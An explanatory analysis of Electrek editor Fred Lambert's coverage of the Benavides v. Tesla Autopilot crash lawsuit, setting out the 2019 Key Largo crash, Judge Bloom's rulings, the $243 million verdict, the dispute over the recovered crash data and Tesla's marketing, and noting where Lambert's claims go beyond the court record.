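# Fred Lambert's reporting on Tesla Autopilot crash lawsuits and the Benavides verdict

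## What happened in the 2019 crash, and what did the jury decide?

Fred Lambert is the editor in chief and main writer of Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles and green energy. He has covered Tesla for years, including lawsuits over crashes involving Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Electrek discloses that it earns income from affiliate links. In his author note, Lambert refers readers to Zalkon.com, where he shares his investment portfolio and monthly green stock ideas. He does not say in the note whether he holds Tesla shares.

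Lambert's reporting centres on the lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The verdict left Tesla owing about $243 million. It was the first verdict to find Autopilot defective, according to coverage collected under Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026.

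### What Autopilot did, and what it left to the driver

Five weeks before the verdict, Bloom ruled on which parts of the case a jury could hear. Her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) contains the fullest neutral account of the car and the crash.

Autopilot in 2019 combined two functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held a set speed and kept a distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, and Autosteer kept the car centred in its lane. The Model S also had forward collision warning, which alerts the driver, and automatic emergency braking, which slows the car before an impact. The two sides disagreed about whether these two features were part of Autopilot. Autopilot was a Level 2 system on the Society of Automotive Engineers' automation scale. The car could steer and manage its speed, but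 the driver had to watch the road and remained responsible for everything the car did.

The car checked that the driver was paying attention by measuring the turning force of their hands on the steering wheel. If it detected too little, it showed a visual reminder and then sounded chimes. Three warnings produced a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. A driver could get around this by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive.

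Tesla's owner's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software still let drivers turn on Autopilot on an ordinary two-lane county road, with its speed limited to 45 mph.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought his Model S early in 2019 and drove it on a 100-mile trip between Boca Raton and the Key Largo area two or three times a week. He had Autopilot on for 84 to 91% of his driving time. In three months he had 23 strikeouts, and he turned the system back on an average of two and a half minutes after each one.

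On the night of 25 April 2019, the driver was on Card Sound Road, an undivided rural road with little lighting, heading toward a T-intersection a few miles from his home. Autopilot was on, but he was also pressing the accelerator, which took the car past its 45 mph limit to about 62 mph while Autosteer kept steering. He had already had one strikeout on that drive, and one more chime would have triggered another.

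McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. A stop sign and a flashing red light marked the intersection. He later agreed that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of it from at least 1,000 feet away, which at his speed is about eleven seconds. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot displayed a visual alert and aborted, with no recorded cause.

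McGee told the police, "I dropped my phone and looked down and I ran the stop sign." The Model S went straight through the intersection and hit the side of the Tahoe, pushing it into Benavides Leon and Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died. Angulo survived with cognitive impairment, chronic pain and post-traumatic stress disorder.

Some details of the last minute remain in dispute. Bloom's order records one visual alert 66 seconds before the crash, telling McGee that cruise control would not brake, and then no others apart from the abort. In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), filed after it lost, Tesla counts one audible and four visual warnings in the final 75 seconds and says the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds. The plaintiffs' lawyer told the court that the data showed his hands off the wheel, according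 to Lambert's account of the trial transcripts in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*. How the plaintiffs obtained that data is also disputed.

### Four claims, of which two reached the jury

Neima Benavides sued Tesla in 2021 on behalf of the estate, Angulo sued in 2022, and the court joined the two cases. McGee settled with the plaintiffs separately and was not a defendant at the trial. Tesla asked Judge Bloom for summary judgment on all four of the plaintiffs' claims, meaning a ruling that each was too weak for any reasonable jury to accept. At this stage a judge must read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour and does not decide who is right.

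The claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation failed. A manufacturing defect is a fault in how a particular car was built, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. They argued that mistakes in AI software might one day count as manufacturing defects, an argument Bloom called specious. The misrepresentation claim failed because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said, though McGee might have.

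The failure-to-warn claim survived, though more narrowly. Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking, but Bloom considered instead whether ordinary people would know the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Given the product's name and Tesla's public statements about it, she held that reasonable people could differ. She treated the on-screen messages to keep hands on the wheel as instructions rather than warnings because they did not mention injury or death. The manual did, but McGee never read it, which in Florida would normally end the claim. It went ahead because a warning's placement can make it defective, and the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings, a professor who studies autonomous systems, testified that the electronic manual was hard to access.

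The design defect claim also survived, as did the request for punitive damages. Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which the state's courts describe as recklessness equivalent to manslaughter. Tesla relied on *Tesla v. Banner*, an Autopilot case in which a Florida appeals court had ruled out punitive damages four months earlier. Bloom replied that the *Banner* court lacked the evidence she had seen that Tesla knew of the danger and had the means to fix it.

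### Why the plaintiffs called the design defective

Florida law has two tests for a design defect. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The plaintiffs pointed to three faults.

The first was that Autopilot worked on roads it was not built for. Engineers call the conditions a system is designed to handle its operational design domain, and confining a system to approved roads by location is called geofencing. Card Sound Road had cross traffic, pedestrians and no centre divider, so it lay outside Autopilot's domain by Tesla's own description. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, showed that the car could already identify the class of road it was on and restrict its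 speed accordingly. General Motors was already geofencing its Super Cruise system. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash the year before, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, recommended that six manufacturers add safeguards to limit such systems "to those conditions for which they were designed". Tesla did not respond. The recommendation was not binding, and Tesla maintains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates carmakers, later rejected it.

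The second fault was weak driver monitoring. Moore argued that a strikeout should have locked McGee out of Autopilot for a week, which would either have removed his access before the crash or made him watch the road to avoid losing it. Tesla called this guesswork. Bloom answered that Tesla had since adopted a week-long suspension itself, and could hardly claim it hadn't considered whether that would help.

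The third was that the car detected the Tahoe and did nothing about it.

All three are weakest on causation. Moore accepted that people run that stop sign without Autopilot, and that McGee could have dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe in a car without it. Cummings said it would be speculative to claim that McGee would have left his phone alone. But the plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash, and a crash can have more than one such factor. They could do that without ruling out those possibilities.

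### Tesla's defence

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and the company said no car on sale anywhere would have overridden him by braking. Its lawyers wrote that emergency braking in 2019 was designed to react to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. They argued that a car that braked for objects beside the road would also brake for objects that weren't there, and might cause crashes.

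To support this, Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington ran a 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo at night towards the side of a Tahoe at roughly McGee's speed, and Tesla reported that none could have avoided the collision. Bloom admitted the night tests but excluded a daytime series in which the cars approached the rear of a target at 25 mph. The plaintiffs objected that the test cars had their driver-assistance features switched off. Testing with those features off matches the crash only if McGee's foot had in fact disabled Autopilot.

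McGee had only partly overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when the driver presses the pedal by up to 20%, and that McGee never pressed harder than that. They also agreed that he had overridden the 45 mph limit and that the car was still steering. They disputed whether pressing the pedal also disabled Autopilot's control of speed and the emergency brakes, and Bloom left that question to the jury.

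The accelerator defence is strong against the complaint that the car should have braked, but much weaker against the complaint about geofencing. If Autosteer had not worked on Card Sound Road, McGee would have had to steer, which would have made it harder to search the floor for his phone. Tesla's lawyers defended the lack of geofencing by citing industry practice. They wrote that more than 70 models on sale in 2019 had driver-assistance systems, and only the Cadillac CT6 had geofencing, as part of a hands-free system that worked differently. This is a fair argument that leaving out geofencing was normal, but a weaker one that Tesla couldn't have included it.

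### The verdict and the money

The jury deliberated for about seven hours and assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), a law firm's note that draws on the verdict form. The verdict does not show which alleged defects persuaded the jurors, so nobody can attribute the 33% to a particular one, such as the missing geofence.

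The jury awarded $129 million in compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses. That was $20 million more than the plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for in closing. Tesla owes only its 33% share of that sum. The split with McGee does not reduce the punitive damages, because they punish Tesla's own conduct.

| | Jury's figure | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59,000,000 | $19,470,000 |
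| Dillon Angulo | $70,000,000 | $23,100,000 |
| Total compensatory damages | $129,000,000 | $42,570,000 |
| Punitive damages | $200,000,000 | $200,000,000 |
| Total | $329,000,000 | $242,570,000 |

The bottom row explains the conflicting headlines. Law360's "$329 million verdict" combines the punitive damages with all the compensatory damages, including the $86.43 million for McGee's share. The later figure of $243 million is what Tesla itself has to pay. Some reports presented the reduced sums as if the jury had awarded them. Virginia Business, for example, gave $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo.

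It mattered a good deal that the victims were bystanders, because in most states a driver who bore 67% of the fault would collect nothing. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the Tesla drivers themselves, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*.

In an "Electrek's Take" published days after the verdict, Lambert says he has no doubt that McGee misused Autopilot and deserves most of the blame. But he calls a 33% share for Tesla "more than fair" because Autopilot was active and did not prevent the crash, and Tesla had been told to improve its geofencing and driver monitoring. He rebukes Tesla's fans for thinking they know better than "the 12 jurors" who heard the evidence. That number is doubtful, since a trade report counted eight jurors and federal rules allow a civil jury of six to 12.

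A bigger problem is Lambert's remark that the two sides "are not that far off from each other" because both put most of the blame on the driver. Tesla put all of the blame on the driver, and would have owed nothing if the jury had agreed. Lambert's judgment of what is fair also covers only the 33%, not the $200 million in punitive damages, which is more than four-fifths of what Tesla has to pay.

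## Did Tesla hide the crash data, as Lambert reported?

On 4 August 2025, three days after the verdict, Lambert wrote in an article drawn from the trial transcripts that Tesla was "undeniably covering up for Autopilot". Court records support much of his chronology. Tesla had the crash data on its servers from the night of the crash, but during the lawsuit it told the plaintiffs that it didn't. However, Judge Bloom had considered before the trial whether Tesla withheld the data on purpose, and she found too little evidence that it had.

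### The upload and the police investigation

After a crash, a Tesla compiles video, sensor and vehicle data into a collision snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into an augmented video that shows what the car's systems detected and were about to do. The data comes from the onboard computer that runs Autopilot.

In his Electrek article, Lambert reports that McGee's car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes of the crash, received an acknowledgement from Tesla's server and then deleted its own copy. Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, worked this out from traces on the Autopilot computer, including the file's name, its address on the server and a checksum, a code that identifies a file's exact contents. The timing is consistent with the crash time of 9:14 p.m. that Thadani and Siddiqui give in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*,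 a Washington Post story from late August 2025. Lambert says the snapshot was stored at 18:16 Pacific time, or 9:16 p.m. in Florida.

The Florida Highway Patrol's homicide investigator, Corporal David Riso, asked for the data in May 2019. He testified that he asked a Tesla lawyer, Ryan McCarthy, whether he needed a subpoena. McCarthy told him to write a letter instead and said he would tell him what to put in it. Riso wrote the letter as instructed, and Tesla sent him call logs, other data from the car's entertainment system and a copy of the owner's manual, but no snapshot.

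Lambert says McCarthy worded the letter to keep the snapshot out of it. The testimony he quotes shows that McCarthy chose the wording and that Riso got an incomplete answer, but not that McCarthy knew Tesla had a snapshot. Lambert tends to treat Tesla as a single person who knew everything on its servers, but much of the argument depends on who at Tesla knew what.

On 19 June Riso took the Autopilot computer and the touchscreen computer to a Tesla service centre in Coral Gables, at a meeting McCarthy had arranged. The technician, Michael Calafell, had never extracted data from an Autopilot computer. He downloaded what he could to Riso's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. Calafell later swore, wrongly, that he had powered up only the touchscreen computer. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla acknowledged that the Autopilot computer had transmitted data during the visit and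 withdrew Calafell's testimony.

An employee's false sworn statement is bad for Tesla, but Lambert oversimplifies the episode. He writes that Tesla falsely said the Autopilot data was corrupted. According to Riso's testimony, Calafell's remark was about the thumb drive, and it isn't clear that the drive ever held Autopilot data. In his heading for this part of the story, Lambert also says the visit corrupted the evidence, but the data survived. Moore's complaint was that powering up the computer starts automatic processes, such as software updates, that put the snapshot at risk.

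### How the plaintiffs recovered the snapshot

Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) is the fullest record of what happened during the lawsuit. The plaintiffs had asked for sanctions, which are penalties for breaking a court's rules or orders. Their request concerned Tesla's conduct in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence.

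The plaintiffs first asked for crash data and an augmented video in May 2023. Tesla produced footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it had never received the complete snapshot. In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any augmented video that existed. The two sides could not agree on the wording of a written order, and at a second hearing in May Tesla said it had no more data to give. That August the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years.

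Lambert credits forensic engineers with recovering the data, but Thadani and Siddiqui reported that the crucial work was done by a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla had proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker strongly opposed this and told the reporters he would recommend it if he wanted to destroy evidence. After long negotiations, Tesla and the plaintiffs agreed on terms for him to examine the contents.

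In October 2024, at a Starbucks near Miami airport, he opened a forensic copy of the computer's memory, which reproduces everything on the chip, including data marked for deletion but not yet overwritten. Within minutes he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Over the next few days he used the data to make an augmented video. He did not testify, so Moore explained the recovered data to the jury.

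Lambert's dates for the last stage don't fit the court record. He writes that Moore found traces of the file in February and March 2025, and that Tesla didn't admit having the snapshot until May, after a subpoena for its server logs and with a sanctions hearing approaching. But Bloom decided the sanctions motion on 14 April. By then Tesla had admitted in its written response that it had had the snapshot since the start of discovery, and the plaintiffs had received everything they had asked for. Tesla may have handed over server logs in May, but those logs cannot have forced the admission.

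Lambert also accuses Tesla of inventing an "auto-delete" feature to explain why it could not find the data on the car's computer. This seems to conflict with his own statement that the car deleted its copy after the upload. Thadani and Siddiqui report that court testimony described that deletion as standard practice for Teslas.

### What the data showed

According to Lambert, the recovered data showed that Autopilot was active and Autosteer was steering. McGee had neither braked nor turned the wheel to override it. The car had logged no "Take Over Immediately" alert, though it could give one. Most importantly, its map flagged the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone", which supports the plaintiffs' argument about geofencing. Moore testified that, despite the flag, the car did not disengage Autopilot or issue a warning.

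Lambert does not mention that McGee was pressing the accelerator. He writes that the system let Autopilot "remain engaged at full speed" in the restricted zone, but McGee was above Autopilot's speed limit only because of the pedal. The closest Lambert comes is quoting Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, who said the snapshot showed "the acceleration and speed".

The omission is serious because both sides thought the data helped them. In the annotated video the jury watched, the car detects a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, and plans a path straight through the parked Tahoe. Tesla's lawyer Joel Smith told jurors this proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. Schreiber said it showed the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

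At 62 mph a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds, so a warning at that point would have come very late. The plaintiffs had stronger evidence in the car's logs, which they said showed that the radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, nearly four seconds away.

### Why Judge Bloom called it negligence

The plaintiffs asked Bloom for a default judgment, which would have won them the case without a trial. Failing that, they asked her to treat it as established that the car was defective and unreasonably dangerous. They made most of the accusations Lambert later reported, including that Tesla had steered Riso away from the snapshot. They also alleged that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the snapshot from the company's servers and that Tesla had later tried to overwrite the data on the car's computer.

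Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. When a snapshot arrives, Tesla's system normally indexes it under the ID of the Autopilot computer that sent it. The system then unpacks the files and distributes them across its storage, where they carry a second ID for the trip. Tesla said it had searched for both IDs, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. Tesla could not check the car's computer at the time because it understood that the Highway Patrol had it.

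This explains how Tesla could have missed the file, but not why both IDs were missing when the file was there. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had indexed the snapshot properly and that someone had later tried to delete it. Thadani and Siddiqui report that an Autopilot software engineer and manager testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. They do not report who did so or why. Their account is hard to reconcile with Lambert's, in which Tesla finally produced an "untouched" file that it had stored since the night of the crash.

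To get a default judgment, the plaintiffs had to show that Tesla had disobeyed an order willfully or in bad faith, that this had harmed their case, and that no lighter penalty would be enough. Bloom held that they had not met the "exceptionally high" burden of proving bad faith. She also found that the delay had not damaged their case, since they had all the data three months before trial and their experts had time to use it. She refused to treat the defect as settled because that would have punished Tesla almost as severely as a default judgment. She did order Tesla to repay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs relating to the snapshot and the augmented video, because of its "negligent failure to timely locate and produce evidence".

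The order does not clear Tesla completely. Bloom ruled on written arguments and depositions, three months before Riso and Moore testified in front of the jury. She also applied a rule that punishes disobedience to court orders, and no such order existed when Riso was asking for the data in 2019 because there was no lawsuit. Her ruling therefore has the least bearing on Lambert's complaint about how Tesla treated the police.

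But the high bar for a default judgment explains only part of her decision. She could have found that Tesla acted willfully and still limited the penalty to costs. Instead, with the allegation about Riso before her, she wrote that she was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence".

The best evidence of deliberate concealment in Lambert's article is Schreiber's statement at trial that Tesla had used the snapshot in its own analysis of the crash. If that is true, someone at Tesla had found the file that the company later said it could not find. But it was a lawyer's claim, and Lambert quotes no witness or document to support it. Smith admitted to Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had been "clumsy" with the data but denied any impropriety. He told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding evidence so helpful to it. That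 is a reasonable point about the trial, but it is weak evidence of what anyone at Tesla thought of the file in 2019.

Lambert was right that Tesla had the data and denied having it, but he went beyond the evidence when he stated as fact that the company lied. He may not have been able to read Bloom's order on 4 August, because she had issued it under seal. It is unclear exactly when the order was unsealed. The reporters Thadani and Siddiqui quoted it by the end of August, and the copy on the federal government's document service is stamped 19 December 2025.

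### Whether the dispute swayed the jury

Lambert wrote that the affair "certainly influenced the jury". Thadani and Siddiqui credited Electrek with reporting the dispute before they did, and they interviewed him. He told them the case might have gone differently if Tesla had been able to "drag this on a little longer", or if the plaintiffs had not copied the Autopilot computer in time. An anonymous source familiar with Tesla's thinking also thought the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings, who like the others did not sit on the jury, agreed and told the press that the jury understood the punitive damages to be a response to a cover-up.

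In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) used this to argue for a new trial, calling the data evidence "the most egregious problem with the trial". Three witnesses had testified about nothing else. The plaintiffs had said throughout that the evidence was relevant only to punitive damages. After the jury had heard it, Bloom ruled that it was not relevant to punitive damages, because they require misconduct that caused the injuries, and what Tesla did with the data after the crash could not have caused it. But she refused to declare a mistrial or give the jury a corrective instruction. She also let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt", meaning that the company hid the data because it knew Autopilot was defective.

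Tesla has a point. The design defect and failure-to-warn claims were about the car and its warnings in 2019, and a file that went missing later cannot have made the car or its warnings worse. The plaintiffs' inference also depended on the jury believing that Tesla had hidden the data deliberately, and Bloom herself had not been persuaded of that. But Tesla overstated her earlier ruling, writing that she had found "no coverup" when she had found too little evidence of one.

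Bloom rejected the whole motion in February 2026. Insurance Journal reported that she answered in general terms, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and Tesla had raised no new arguments.

### A finding of willful violations, in another case

Another Florida judge did find that Tesla had willfully violated discovery orders, in a case unrelated to Autopilot. Nicholas Garcia and his passenger, Jazmin Alcala, died in September 2021 when his Model 3 hit a crest in a Coral Gables road, left the road and caught fire. The car had reached up to 90 mph in the last five seconds, according to CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. The families blame a suspension failure and a battery fire. Garcia had taken the car in for service over steering and suspension problems four days before the crash.

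They wanted Tesla's records of tests in which cars hit bumps and uneven surfaces. In November 2023 Tesla's lawyers told the state court that it had already produced them all. In March 2025, five days before a deposition, Tesla produced another 8,100 pages, including records of a "Sine Wave Test", which simulates a car's underside striking the ground after a rise in the road much like the one in Coral Gables. In June its lawyers wrote that they had found no Test Incident Reports, the documents in which Tesla's engineers record such tests. In July, four days before a sanctions hearing, Tesla handed over about 123,000 pages of reports and other test documents.

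That October, Judge Michael Robinson found that Tesla had "acted willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" for two court orders, as Lambert reported in Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for 'willful' and 'deliberate' violations in fatal crash lawsuit*. Robinson called the statement that there were no incident reports "not credible". He also found that Tesla had intentionally stripped the file names and metadata from the 123,000 pages to make them harder to use. Like Bloom, he ordered Tesla to pay only fees and costs, but he warned that he could strike its defences if it committed further violations.

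The case had not ended by late 2026. Robinson had already postponed the trial from September 2025 to January 2026 because of Tesla's conduct. In *Fla. Judge OKs Battery Testimony In Fatal Tesla Crash Trial*, Minsky (2026) reported in April that a Florida judge, probably in the same case, would let experts testify about whether a defective battery had started a fire that killed two teenagers. In Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, a family that appears to be Alcala's asked the court to end the case in its favour over missing records of underbody tests. According to flyingpenguin's *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*, a blog post fiercely critical of Tesla, the court issued a second sanction on 19 August 2026 and set the trial for 30 November. It is unclear whether the trial began then.

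Lambert saw "a clear pattern" across the two lawsuits, and there is some resemblance. The Benavides plaintiffs had also accused Tesla of deliberately producing data in an unsearchable format, which is close to what Robinson found. His ruling makes it harder to give Tesla the benefit of the doubt about its conduct in discovery, but it came from a different court, concerned different records, and can't establish why Tesla failed to find the snapshot from McGee's car.

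By July 2026 Lambert appears to have merged the two cases. He writes in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* that "the trial judge" in Benavides penalised Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an outside researcher retrieved data that Tesla had said did not exist. The recovered data belongs to Benavides, but the date and the quoted words match Robinson's order, which Lambert had reported correctly the previous autumn. Bloom had sanctioned Tesla six months before that order, for negligence. Readers of the July article would think she had found the violations willful and deliberate, which she had declined to do.

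## Did Tesla's marketing lead drivers to rely too much on Autopilot?

Lambert has built his argument about marketing over several articles. In his August 2025 commentary on the verdict, he faulted Tesla for ignoring advice to improve its geofencing and driver monitoring. In February 2026, he wrote in Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* that Tesla "marketed Autopilot in a way that encouraged drivers to over-rely on it". In July 2026, he wrote in Electrek that Tesla's marketing and communications led McGee to believe Autopilot would prevent the crash, and that McGee "therefore thought he could be on his phone".

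Taken together, the articles argue that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, overstated what Autopilot could do, so McGee believed it would prevent a crash and took his eyes off the road. They also argue that Tesla had done nothing to stop Autopilot from working on a road it wasn't designed for.

Nobody disputes that McGee looked down, or that the software let him use Autopilot on Card Sound Road. The complaint about geofencing doesn't depend on Tesla's advertising. The marketing argument therefore depends on whether Tesla oversold Autopilot and whether that is why McGee trusted it. The evidence is strong on the first point but much weaker on the second.

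### What Tesla and Musk told the public

Bloom's summary judgment order quotes many of the statements the plaintiffs collected. The one closest to the facts of the crash is from September 2016, when Musk described improvements to the car's radar braking. He said the car didn't need to recognise an object, because "it just knows that there's something dense that it is going to hit". His examples included a truck crossing the road and an alien spaceship. He thought the braking would probably work better with Autopilot on, since the computer would know the car's likely path and could most likely bring it to a complete stop. Autopilot was on in McGee's car when it detected the Tahoe, but the car did not brake.

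Musk and Tesla also made broader claims. In October 2016 Musk said that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers, and around the same time he called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem". In a 2017 TED talk he predicted that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove them. Tesla told viewers in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one car crashed during filming.

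Some of the material is less damning when read in full. According to the order, Musk claimed in April 2019, two days before the crash, that Autopilot was too advanced to need driver monitoring. In the passage the order quotes, he made the bold prediction that monitoring would become pointless once the system was far more reliable than a person, and compared human drivers to lift operators. But he also said he thought the car would still have to detect hands on the wheel "for at least six months".

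Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that choosing the word "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead. NHTSA had also concluded that the name was misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control, and noted that other carmakers generally use more cautious words such as "assist".

There is less evidence of what drivers thought. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, believed the car could drive itself. McGee didn't believe that, but he did believe the car would brake for an obstacle, and the survey figure doesn't show how many people shared this narrower belief. Cummings told jurors that Tesla promoted Autopilot in ways that encourage misuse, according to Local 10's *Expert calls Tesla Autopilot ‘defective’ in Miami federal trial* (2025). Before the trial, though, she had conceded she had no scientific study or data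 showing that the name confused drivers.

### What McGee believed, and where he got the idea

McGee told the jury, "I trusted the technology too much," according to Michigan Public (2025). He said he had expected the car to warn him and brake if it detected something in front of it. In his deposition, he had called Autopilot a "copilot" and said he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

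He also said he knew that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for stop signs or traffic lights, and that watching for them was his job. A driver can accept that responsibility and still expect the car to brake before it hits a truck. Bloom compared him to a captain who is in charge of the voyage but trusts his copilot to step in. But his own understanding of Autopilot gave him no reason to think he could safely look down as he approached a stop sign a few miles from his home.

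It is harder to show that Tesla's marketing gave him these expectations. Bloom wrote in the order that there was no evidence McGee had seen the commercial, or had heard or read anything Musk said about the car. McGee did not think Musk had influenced his decision to buy it. He said his ideas came from information on the car and probably from videos he had watched online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving Teslas hands-free. Those videos are the best support for Lambert's claim, but McGee was unsure where he had watched them, and the order doesn't identify who made the hands-free one.

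McGee may also have learned to trust Autopilot by using it, since he had it on for most of his driving over three months. Robert Sumwalt, a former head of the NTSB, acknowledged that drivers can become complacent when a highly automated system seems reliable. If that happened to him, it supports the complaint about weak driver monitoring but not the one about marketing.

Lambert is also too certain about why McGee reached for the phone. According to the order, the thought "My car's got it" was Cummings's description of McGee's state of mind, and McGee had not testified to it himself. Asianet Newsable reported that she gave the jury a similar account of a driver who picks up his phone "because my copilot is driving". McGee's testimony about trusting the technology makes her reading plausible, but Lambert presents it as fact.

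### Would better warnings have made a difference?

The owner's manual contradicted much of what McGee expected. It warned that cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle in some situations, especially above 50 mph, and that emergency braking was designed to make an impact less severe, not to avoid one. It said that relying on either feature to prevent a collision could cause serious injury or death. Before using Autosteer for the first time, McGee also had to accept an on-screen message telling him to use it only if he would pay close attention and be ready to take over.

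In its post-trial motion, Tesla responded to the complaint that the electronic manual was hard to reach by saying that most people now get their information electronically and that the manual was available "at the touch of a button". Tesla made a better argument that a printed manual would probably have made no difference, because McGee had never read the ones for his other cars. It added that he had ignored the car's alerts on the night of the crash, and that a driver who ignores a warning can't blame the crash on its wording.

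The plaintiffs answered that McGee's failure to read the manual had no bearing on their other complaint, that the car's alerts were too weak to regain a driver's attention. That is fair, but his testimony made their argument about the manual harder. He said that even if he had read its warnings, he would probably still have expected the car to stop. The plaintiffs seem to have used this to argue that the warnings were inadequate, though it is at least as good a reason to think that no manual would have changed his mind.

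McGee's indifference to warnings makes the failure-to-warn claim weaker than the design defect claim. More warnings are unlikely to protect a driver who ignores chimes and doesn't read manuals. But he can't ignore a system that won't switch on, so his indifference helps the plaintiffs' case for geofencing and longer lockouts.

### Why the jury heard Musk's words

On 30 June 2025, Bloom refused Tesla's request to exclude Musk's statements, even though McGee had not heard them. Her *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida) held that the statements would help jurors decide whether an ordinary consumer would have expected Autopilot to warn of the crash or avoid it.

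Tesla argued that Musk had been talking about future fully self-driving cars. Bloom thought he appeared to be discussing Autopilot in general, and she pointed out that Tesla was constantly updating it. She said Tesla could still object at trial to any statement that was clearly about the future or only about fully self-driving cars.

Bloom admitted Tesla's promotional videos for the same reason, whether or not McGee had seen them. Tesla said that one of them, "Paint it Black", showed capabilities it hoped to achieve later, and that an accompanying blog post might have made this clear. Bloom replied that people could have watched the video without reading the post. But she excluded Sumwalt's testimony that Musk had once hung up on him, because the plaintiffs could not show why he had done so.

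After losing, Tesla said the plaintiffs had gone well beyond what Bloom allowed by repeatedly using forward-looking statements about complete autonomy. It called Musk's words irrelevant and prejudicial. Tesla said he had never claimed that Autopilot had a geofence or a camera to monitor the driver, or that 2019 cars would stop for stop signs or objects outside their lane. It said he had cautioned that Autopilot did not account for stop signs or traffic lights.

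Tesla's complaint is reasonable for predictions such as the one about sleeping drivers, but it doesn't deal with what Musk said about radar in 2016. He was describing braking improvements two and a half years before the crash, and said the car would brake for anything dense that it was going to hit. The Tahoe was off the road but straight ahead of McGee's car, so ordinary buyers could have taken Musk's words to cover it.

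Lambert's colleague Jameson Dow disputed Tesla's position in Electrek's *Tesla says Musk Autopilot claims should not have been heard*. He argued that Tesla has historically avoided paid advertisements in traditional media, closed its public relations department and left Musk to speak for the company. He concluded that Musk's statements are "roughly the only source of Tesla's advertising" and that jurors needed to hear them to know what the public believed. Dow accepted that Tesla and Musk often said Autopilot was not full self-driving, but thought that on balance Musk's claims could have led a driver to expect more of a Tesla than of any other car.

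This is a good argument for letting the jury hear Musk, though "only source" is an exaggeration because Tesla also published videos and safety reports. Dow also dismisses Tesla's point that no other car could have avoided the crash, since Tesla was telling buyers that its cars were better than the rest. That reasoning works if the test for a design defect is what consumers expect, but not if it is whether a reasonable alternative design existed.

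Musk's statements had a more limited role in punitive damages. Before the trial, Bloom cited Tesla's public statements among the evidence that could support them, and a Marquette University Law School blog post predicted that the punitive damages claim would bring Musk's words before the jury. By Tesla's account, Bloom ruled at the close of evidence that jurors could not use his statements to decide whether to punish Tesla, because McGee had not heard them and they had not caused the crash. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers still urged the jury to use punitive damages to make the company choose its words more carefully.

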